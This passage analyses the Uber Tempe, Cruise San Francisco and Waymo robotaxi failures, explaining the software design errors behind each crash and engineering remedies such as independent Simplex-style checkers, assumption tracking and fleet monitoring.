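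According to the NTSB's final analysis, the software could identify pedestrians anywhere. It might even predict a mid-block crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported a broader limitation, that the car could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

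Uber's staff knew that people cross roads mid-block. The company trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. But the software did not include crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

### How discarding history hides movement

The pedestrian's measured movement could have made up for the missing goal, but the software left much of it unused. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

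In a simplified example, a woman walks across a road at a steady 1.6 metres a second, and a car's software records her position every half second. The car's lane begins 4 metres from her starting point, so she will be in it when the car arrives 3 seconds after she sets off. The software needs at least two positions to calculate her speed. If her label changes at every reading and the software discards her earlier positions each time, it has only one position to work with and treats her as standing still.

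| Time | Position | Label | Forecast for 3 s, history discarded | Forecast for 3 s, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Vehicle | 0 m | Unknown |
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | Other | 0.8 m | 4.8 m |
| 1 s | 1.6 m | Vehicle | 1.6 m | 4.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.4 m | Bicycle | 2.4 m | 4.8 m |

The software that keeps the pedestrian's tracking history predicts after half a second that she will be in the car's lane. The other program, which does not keep that history, repeatedly detects what it treats as a new stationary object, each slightly closer to the lane than the last.

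The same calculation works with rough figures from Tempe. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median kerb at 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which the NTSB's lane widths place about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was walking at nearly 1.8 metres a second. At that pace she would be 13 metres from the kerb when the car arrived, which was inside the car's lane, about 10 to 14 metres from the kerb. An error of 15% in her speed would still have left her in the lane. The positions the car had measured by 3.9 seconds before impact were therefore enough to predict the collision.

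Keeping her tracking history might not have been enough alone. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her label had stayed the same long enough for the software to have a little history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles there. A lidar that measures speed directly, like Aurora's, would also have been of limited help, because it measures speed along its beam and Herzberg was walking almost at right angles to it.

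### A one-second delay to avoid false alarms

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or by increasing its deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this *action suppression*. If the hazard remained after that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. At Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

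Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently for no reason. That fear had some basis, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking. It accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that combining the delay with a rule against braking merely to soften a crash made testing more dangerous.

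The rule delayed braking by one second only when moderate braking could not avoid the hazard, which was when the car most needed to brake. At Tempe, the car travelled about 19 of its remaining 22 metres during that second. The delay was based on the assumption that a sudden alarming result was probably an error, like the filter on Hakuto-R that treated a sudden jump in altitude as a sensor fault.

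Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, it would still have hit her at more than 30 miles an hour, because Uber limited how quickly its deceleration could increase. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to under 25 miles an hour. These are rough estimates from the recorded speeds, but they suggest that, because of the bad forecasts, the software registered an emergency only after most of the time available for stopping had passed.

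### What the changing labels could have revealed

The car had evidence of its error long before the last 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB's timeline lists five label changes individually and several more between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. A real object doesn't turn from a vehicle into something else and back within a second, so at least some of the labels had to be wrong. In Pollock's terms, the changes undercut every forecast that depended on the label.

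A program could have used this evidence by counting label changes and raising an alarm at, for example, the third change within two seconds. It would have had to link detections by position, because Uber's software treated a relabelled object as new, which would have reset a count kept for each object. The alarm would then have come about 3.8 seconds before impact.

The car was then about 72 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's braking limits. Gentle braking from then on, at 2 metres per second squared, would still have delayed its arrival at that point by about 0.9 seconds and cut its speed on arrival from 39 miles an hour to about 24. Herzberg would have walked another metre and a half in that time, which might or might not have been enough to clear the car. The software would also have had nearly a second longer to respond.

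An early, gentle response makes false alarms less disruptive. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the passengers notice a slight slowing. A monitor that could only brake at full strength would need much stronger evidence before acting, so it would act later.

Nobody has published how often Uber's labels changed for harmless objects, which is a weakness of this proposal. If the labels for bushes, signs and parked cars also kept changing, the alarm would have sounded constantly, and a car that slowed each time would have been a nuisance to other drivers. Requiring the object to be moving towards the car's lane would remove many of these alarms. The threshold of three changes in two seconds was also chosen with hindsight, so a fair test would need recordings of many ordinary drives.

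The 4brad blog post *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* suggests also using the same uncertainty to sound an alert so that the operator pays particular attention. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking hard no later than about 2 seconds before impact. An alert 3.8 seconds before impact would have left the operator about 1.8 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake.

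### A simple checker that can overrule a complex planner

An alarm also needs the authority to change what the car does. Engineers often provide this with the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The same division of labour also goes by the name "doer and checker". *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

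- A *high-performance controller* does the work. It may be complex, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A *high-assurance controller* is simpler and can keep the system safe, perhaps at the cost of speed or comfort.
- A *decision module* watches the system's state and the main controller's proposed actions. It switches to the high-assurance controller if those actions may be unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

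The decision module has to act before the danger becomes unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not crashed, but no controller can stop it in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the safety rule now from the smaller set of states from which a controller can keep satisfying it. The decision module has to intervene while the car is still in the smaller set.

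Hobbs and colleagues also describe a rescue by a checker of this kind. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The complex "controller" in this case was the pilot, and the checker needed only the aircraft's path and the position of the ground, not the reason he had stopped flying properly.

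Checking a car's path is harder, because the checker needs to track where obstacles are and predict where they are going. If it takes this information from the main software, it will repeat that software's mistakes. A checker that used Uber's forecasts would have approved the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. *Certified Control*, which cites the Tempe crash, argues that the classic runtime monitor is insufficient for self-driving cars.

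Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, therefore gave the checker its own way of finding obstacles. Their program separates lidar returns from the ground and groups the remainder into obstacles, using geometry instead of a trained network. It does not label them. Avoiding a collision requires a path that misses every occupied area, and that depends on where the areas are, whatever occupies them. The program works as follows:

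1. It compares its own obstacles with those on the main software's list.
2. If one is missing from the list, it checks whether the car and the obstacle could meet within the time the car needs to stop.
3. If they could, it brakes.

Because the program is so simple, engineers can calculate when it will work. A car at speed v, with a response delay L and a maximum deceleration a, needs a distance of vL + v²/2a to stop. If the program is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height from at least that far away, the car can always stop for it. In the researchers' simulation, this gave a maximum safe speed of 17.7 metres a second, about 40 miles an hour. When they removed obstacles from the main software's list, the outcomes below that speed matched those of a car that braked at once. They also tested the detection program on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes, with 7,565 obstacles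 that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses, but the researchers inspected these by hand and attributed all of them to inaccurate reference labels or to the program splitting one object into two.

Bansal and colleagues list Tempe among the crashes that motivated their work, but the version of their checker that they tested would probably not have prevented it. The checker intervenes only when the main software has failed to detect an obstacle, and Uber's software tracked Herzberg until impact, though with the wrong labels. They acknowledge that once the main software detects a deer, for example, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Their guarantee also covers only stationary obstacles, and the Uber car was travelling faster than 40 miles an hour.

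To catch a bad forecast, a checker must make its own forecast. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a checker that assumes another vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time, and calculates the area that each vehicle could occupy. If the areas overlap, a safety controller takes over. The same assumption, applied to Herzberg's positions, gives the correct forecast by 3.9 seconds before impact, as long as the checker forecasts about four seconds ahead and keeps its own record of where she has been. The checker would also raise false alarms whenever someone walks briskly to the kerb and stops, so engineers would have to shorten its forecast or make its response milder.

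Simplex also restricts the main controller, which may act only where engineers have proved that the backup can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a more cautious proof restricts it further. They also report that a common alternative, a filter that continually corrects the main controller's commands, can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still proposes the basic Simplex design for systems with trained networks, because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach.

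### The emergency brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo had something close to an independent checker. Its factory-fitted City Safety system used its own radar and camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It warned the driver of a likely collision and braked if the driver did not respond. Uber and Volvo had arranged for the system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

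The NTSB gives two reasons why Uber disabled Volvo's collision-avoidance system while its own system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for deciding which system's commands took priority if both sent them. In a Simplex design, the decision module supplies that rule, but Uber's car had no equivalent.

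Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even when the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

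Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 miles an hour, almost exactly the car's speed at the time. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result on a test track with a real XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that City Safety might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

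In the simulation, City Safety started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. Its advantage therefore came more from braking immediately and hard than from recognizing the danger sooner.

### The operator and the probable cause

With City Safety off and hard braking suppressed, the operator was the only remaining safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

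The software did not alert the safety driver when it began to suppress braking, although IEEE Spectrum reported that it did. An alert then would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.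 It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash, so it is reasonable to name the operator first. But research on automation consistently finds that people are poor at watching for rare failures, as the NTSB pointed out. The design relied on one person to do this for hours and did not warn her when the software was unsure, so it was likely to fail eventually.

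### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December. By then it had changed each design decision that had contributed to the crash. The software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. It no longer suppressed hard braking, and it braked even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so that City Safety could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds.

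At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. This is evidence that the sensors had supplied enough information. It is weaker evidence that the new software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers had already studied this crash.

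Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But Uber was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, and a car braking from 25 needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 45.

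## San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi that misread a collision and dragged a woman

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries. Unlike the Uber car's bad forecast in Tempe five years earlier, this error was about a collision that had already happened.

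Most public knowledge of the crash comes from one filing. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached (Cruise, 2024). Cruise hired both firms, and the public version leaves out much of the engineering detail. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety researcher Koopman (2024) merged the filing's timelines into one and advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light.

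### Two collisions in three seconds

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside the Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off, and the pedestrian walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi's software had already been tracking her for about 30 seconds. It correctly predicted that she would clear its lane in time, and the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was still crossing that lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane.

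| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian imply a possible collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends steering and braking commands |
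| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The planning software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other. Cruise staff later called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable.

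Exponent's stopping calculation suggests that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent concluded that it might have hit her anyway. Braking as late as 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, from 6.55 metres away, would have just avoided contact. Judging by its recorded speeds, the robotaxi was still about 23 metres from that point of contact when the Nissan hit her. A human driver would probably have hit her, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, by Exponent's estimate.

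The robotaxi braked for an object in the road ahead that it could not identify. It treated the object as a possible person, a response similar to the catch-all label in the sofa example. But it sent the braking command half a second after the woman landed, and slowed by only 0.5 miles an hour before hitting her.

### Why the software diagnosed a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, whereas a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

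To locate the impact, the software checked where its tracking had placed nearby objects just before the collision. The woman was so low and so close to the car that the lidars used for this purpose could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore put her beside the car instead of in front of it.

Unlike in Herzberg's case in Tempe, the software's classification of the woman made no difference. Cruise's software treated anything it hit that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it would have responded the same way if it had recognised her. Exponent also found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The problem was in the design, which relied on an object's last tracked position even when the tracking had become unreliable.

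A second location error then made the car move. It was already in the outermost lane, where an outermost lane stop was supposed to end. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software calculated that the car still had to move over. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong diagnosis.

### Evidence that someone was under the car

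The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. By then it had evidence that the collision was not a simple side impact. Its front wheel had run over something, which triggered the anti-lock brakes. Its left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs while she was under the car, but never classified or tracked them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car, and notes that recognising them would have prevented the dragging without any extra sensor.

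The woman's disappearance was another clue. A pedestrian who has bumped into the side of a car should still be beside it, where the sensors can usually see her. If the software loses track of her at the moment of a collision, an obvious place to look is under the car. Software loses track of pedestrians too often in ordinary traffic to raise an alarm each time, but collisions with them are rare. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's summary of its investigation, lists only five between Cruise cars and pedestrians.

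The car stopped because of another misdiagnosis. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so its wheels turned at different speeds. According to Luu, whose notes summarise the Quinn Emanuel timeline, the car's systems registered this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. Hakuto-R's software had also wrongly classified a working sensor as faulty, with disastrous results, but here the mistake helped because the car was programmed to stop when it detected a possible fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

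### When pulling over is unsafe

Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman notes that, despite its name, this is only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over protects a car from other traffic and clears the lane for emergency vehicles. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and Exponent's published analysis describes no check for this. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the cars' ability to detect people underneath them, but senior managers decided against it.

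A simple calculation shows how much that check matters. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of dragging them, and w the harm of blocking the lane for another half minute. Moving is better only if pH is less than w, which means p must be less than w/H. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as the delay, the car should move only when the probability is below one in 10,000. When the car has just hit a presumed pedestrian, there is no basis for assuming the probability is that low without checking. The answer may differ on a fast motorway, where w is much larger because another vehicle could hit a stopped car.

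Koopman suggests Cruise may have favoured moving quickly because its stranded cars had drawn public criticism for blocking streets. The Quinn Emanuel report does not give this reason.

### What remote staff saw

Cruise had people who could have made this check. Within seconds of the collision, the car sent a three-second video of it to a remote assistance centre in Arizona. Operators connected to the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds of impact, but it was already pulling over. In Cruise's internal interviews, one operator described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet, and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already moving to the side. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators late and could not interview them.

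Cruise's remote staff stepped in only when a car requested help, and did not drive the cars or supervise them continuously. This car made a request but did not wait for an answer. Waiting a few more seconds would have given it the judgement of someone who had seen the collision. Koopman found no sign that the remote staff called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

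More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead officials. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

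### The recall of 950 vehicles

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year should expect one to ten such collisions annually, though the company's chief executive had reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

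Cruise updated the software and reported that a car with the new version would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not explain in its filings how the new version chooses a response. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, this result is only weak evidence of how the software would respond to other collisions. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

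### Tracking the assumptions behind a decision

A more general remedy is for a robot to monitor whether the conditions its software relies on still hold. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, developed a method for this:

1. Designers list the assumptions behind the robot's algorithms, for example that the camera image has little noise or that the wheels turn at the expected speed. They write a program, called an *alignment checker*, to test each one. They also add a few *progress checkers*, which measure how the task is going.
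2. As the robot works, the checkers produce a set of scores.
3. The robot finds past runs with similar scores and uses their delays to correct its own forecast.

The forecast total time is t + Cη, where t is the time already spent, C is the planner's estimate of the remaining time if every assumption holds, and η is the ratio of actual to planned time for the remainder of a similar past run.

Suppose a robot has worked for 60 seconds, expects to need 100 more and has a limit of 220. Three similar runs have factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 2, and are weighted by similarity at 50%, 30% and 20%. Multiplying the expected 100 seconds by each factor and adding the 60 already spent gives totals of 180, 210 and 260 seconds. The first two are within the limit, so the robot estimates an 80% chance of finishing in time.

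The researchers tried the method on three tasks. In the first, a simulated robot drove through mazes to its charger while the researchers interfered with its camera and wheels. The robot tended to take longer when the checkers detected violations at a higher rate, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 depending on the maze. In the second, a simulated robot crossed a grid with a partly wrong model of its world. In the third, a real robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. In all three tasks, the method distinguished successes from failures well by halfway through the time limit. Alignment checkers generally gave useful warnings earlier than progress checkers, especially in the first and third tasks, where a camera showed the whole scene from the start.

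Alignment checkers also responded faster to sudden changes. When the researchers added camera noise a minute into one run, the chance of success predicted from these checkers fell at once. The chance predicted from progress stayed high for much longer because the robot had started well.

Two other runs exposed weaknesses. In one, the researchers damaged the simulated robot's wheels more severely than in any training run. The checkers detected the problem, but the robot kept predicting success for some time. In the other, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for unexpected movement malfunctioned, so the alignment checkers missed the problem, but the progress checkers detected it within about 40 seconds.

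The method also requires a lot of code. For the maze robot, it took more than 2,700 lines, compared with about 1,100 for the software that drove the robot. Checking only the assumptions about sensors worked nearly as well in that task, which suggests that designers can omit some checkers. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) also objects that the checks could require more computation than the original algorithm, and that a robot can exploit a loophole in its goal without violating any assumption.

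### What the method would have needed in San Francisco

Applied to Cruise's car, the method would have started with a list of the assumptions that made pulling over safe:

| Assumption | Evidence against it | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking gives the true position of whatever the car hit | Tracking was intermittent | 2 seconds before impact |
| Nobody is under the car | The front wheel ran over something; a camera showed legs | Within about a quarter of a second after impact |
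| The wheels can turn freely | The left front wheel spun | 3.8 seconds after impact |

The first violation was undercutting evidence, meaning that it removed the reason to trust the software's diagnosis of a side impact without showing where the woman was. It was available almost four seconds before the car began to pull over. The comparison of wheel speeds is the only one of these checks known to have stopped the car, and it came after the dragging had begun.

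Detecting a violated assumption would not have been enough if the car had then relied on past runs to judge how much it mattered. Cruise probably had no training runs with a person trapped under a car, so the forecast could have failed as it did for the robot with damaged wheels. A fixed rule would have been safer. After hitting a possible person, the car would stay still and wait for remote staff if any of these assumptions was in doubt. Cao and colleagues caution that their method could be hard to apply to driving.

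The checkers would also have needed suitable evidence. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, notes that an explicit test is valid only where its estimates of the robot's surroundings and its physical assumptions fit the task. A checker that used Cruise's tracking data to check whether anyone was under the car would have wrongly placed the woman beside it and let the car move. Like the independent checker proposed for cases such as Tempe, a checker here would have needed its own source of information, such as the camera image or the jolt from the front wheel.

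## Waymo, 2025 and 2026: school buses, floods and closed lanes

Between September 2025 and November 2026, driverless cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, drove past stopped school buses, into a flooded road and into closed freeway lanes. The errors with buses and lanes recurred in several cities because cars with the same software can all draw the same false conclusion.

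The main evidence is the recall reports that Waymo had to file with NHTSA. In these recalls, Waymo, which owns the whole fleet, updates the software or limits where the cars may drive, rather than bringing them to a workshop. The reports are short and Waymo wrote them, so they give causes but contain none of the second-by-second data that the NTSB had for Tempe.

### A wrong guess about what a bus was going to do

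US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and wait until the signals stop. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had programmed its cars to avoid holding up *priority vehicles*, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the software sometimes concluded that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. In Waymo's words, it then "reasoned that it should proceed".

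The cars had detected the bus, since they were already responding to it. The software's prediction was wrong because it misjudged whether its car was obstructing anyone. It also gave the duty to avoid obstructing others too much weight against the duty to wait for the bus. A car must wait while a school bus's stop arm is out even if it is in the bus's way, so the software should have stayed put whatever it predicted.

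The rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo has not published how its software compares the two possible mistakes, but an invented example shows how a new prediction method can expose an old flaw. Suppose the software treats wrongly passing a bus as four times as bad as needlessly holding one up, and let r be the probability that the car is in the way. Staying has an expected loss of r and moving has an expected loss of 4(1 − r), so moving has the lower expected loss once r exceeds 80%. If the old method gave 60% for a typical scene and the new one gives 85%, the car now drives off, although the weights have not changed. If the designers had made wrongful passing 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would have been 99.9% and the car would have stayed under either method.

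Waymo changed how its software weighs priorities, so that clearing the way no longer takes precedence over waiting for a school bus with active signals. This is a more reliable fix than a better forecast alone, because the car's behaviour no longer depends on a difficult judgement about intentions.

The cars also had evidence against the conclusion. Bus drivers normally retract the stop arm before leaving, so an extended arm strongly suggests that the bus is not about to move. Just before setting off, a car could have checked whether its reason for stopping still applied, using only the signal that had made it stop.

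### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the water was impassable. The car detected that it might be, slowed down and carried on. Waymo described the general defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for potentially impassable water on faster roads.

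Here too, the software detected the hazard and correctly identified the danger. But it gave that danger too little weight and chose too weak a response.

Slowing down first is sensible because it gives the software more time to examine the water before it must decide whether to stop. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour, but less than 6 metres from 15 miles an hour. By the water's edge, however, the software has to choose between stopping and going in, and driving slowly does not make deep water passable. A car that slows but doesn't stop can combine the faults of stopping and driving on, because it may annoy or endanger the traffic behind it and still end up in the flood.

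Water depth is hard to measure directly because shallow and deep water can look the same on the surface. A detailed map of the dry road could help. Still water is level, so its greatest depth is the height of the road at the water's edge minus the height of the lowest mapped point under the water. If those heights are 102.0 and 101.2 metres, the water is up to 80 centimetres deep. The calculation is unreliable for flowing water, because the surface may slope and the current may have washed the road away. Waymo's filing does not mention such a method.

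### Gaps between cones

Waymo's cars also entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo lists 13 cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane on 18 May.

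Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The filing does not divide the seven cars between these causes. The Washington Times (2026) quotes passenger Elliot Slade as saying the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reproduces his description of the car going through cones and swerving around large trucks. His account would fit a car trying to keep clear of merging traffic, though a passenger can't see how the software set its priorities.

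Cones are difficult for a machine that reasons mainly about space. They stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them, and a lidar can measure each gap precisely. Drivers know by convention not to drive through a row of cones. The simple obstacle checker that Bansal and colleagues built would not have helped, because it checks for occupied areas in the car's path and the gap was empty. Catching this error would require another source of information, such as a list of planned closures. That list could have included the Phoenix zones, but not a lane that a crew closes at short notice.

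### How monitoring found the bus error

The tests described so far for a moving robot must work within seconds. A company can also look for errors across its fleet over days and weeks, which is how Waymo found the bus behaviour. The August software had reached most of the fleet by mid-September. Waymo told NHTSA that on 22 September its field monitoring picked up a car that had slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then driven past the extended stop arm. In October its engineers analysed a rise in such events and identified the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and the update reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

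Comparing error rates across a fleet is a powerful test for errors that its cars share. Suppose the old software improperly passed a school bus once every 10 million miles, and the new software did so ten times as often. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the average would rise from 0.2 violations a week to 2. Four violations in two weeks would be ordinary for the new software, but the old software would produce that many in fewer than one in a thousand two-week periods.

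The test works only for events that somebody has thought to count, and it doesn't protect the people present at the early ones. The update was finished eight weeks after the first known case. At the rate NHTSA gave, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations from that period and reported no collisions.

It is also uncertain how much credit the monitoring deserves. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of a media report with video of a Waymo car in Atlanta on 22 September. The car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. Waymo gives the same date for its first known case but describes a car that only slowed, so these may be two events. It is unclear from the recall filing whether Waymo's engineers began their analysis before or after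 the video became public.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

Incidents continued after the November update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

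The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered.

This failure differed from the one in the recall. It was reasonable for the software to be uncertain about a fact, keep the car still and request help. The error came from the check. A change that stops cars from clearing the way for buses could not have prevented that error, so the fact that cars kept passing buses after November does not by itself show that the original correction failed.

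The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No" or what images the worker had. A remote worker generally sees only what the car sends, which is less than its sensors record. Asking a person helps when the measurements are adequate but the software cannot interpret an unusual scene. For example, the Cruise operators who saw a pedestrian hit the car's bonnet understood at once what their car's software had misclassified. If the uncertainty comes from a blurred or blocked view, a person looking at the same view will often be unsure too, or wrong in the same way.

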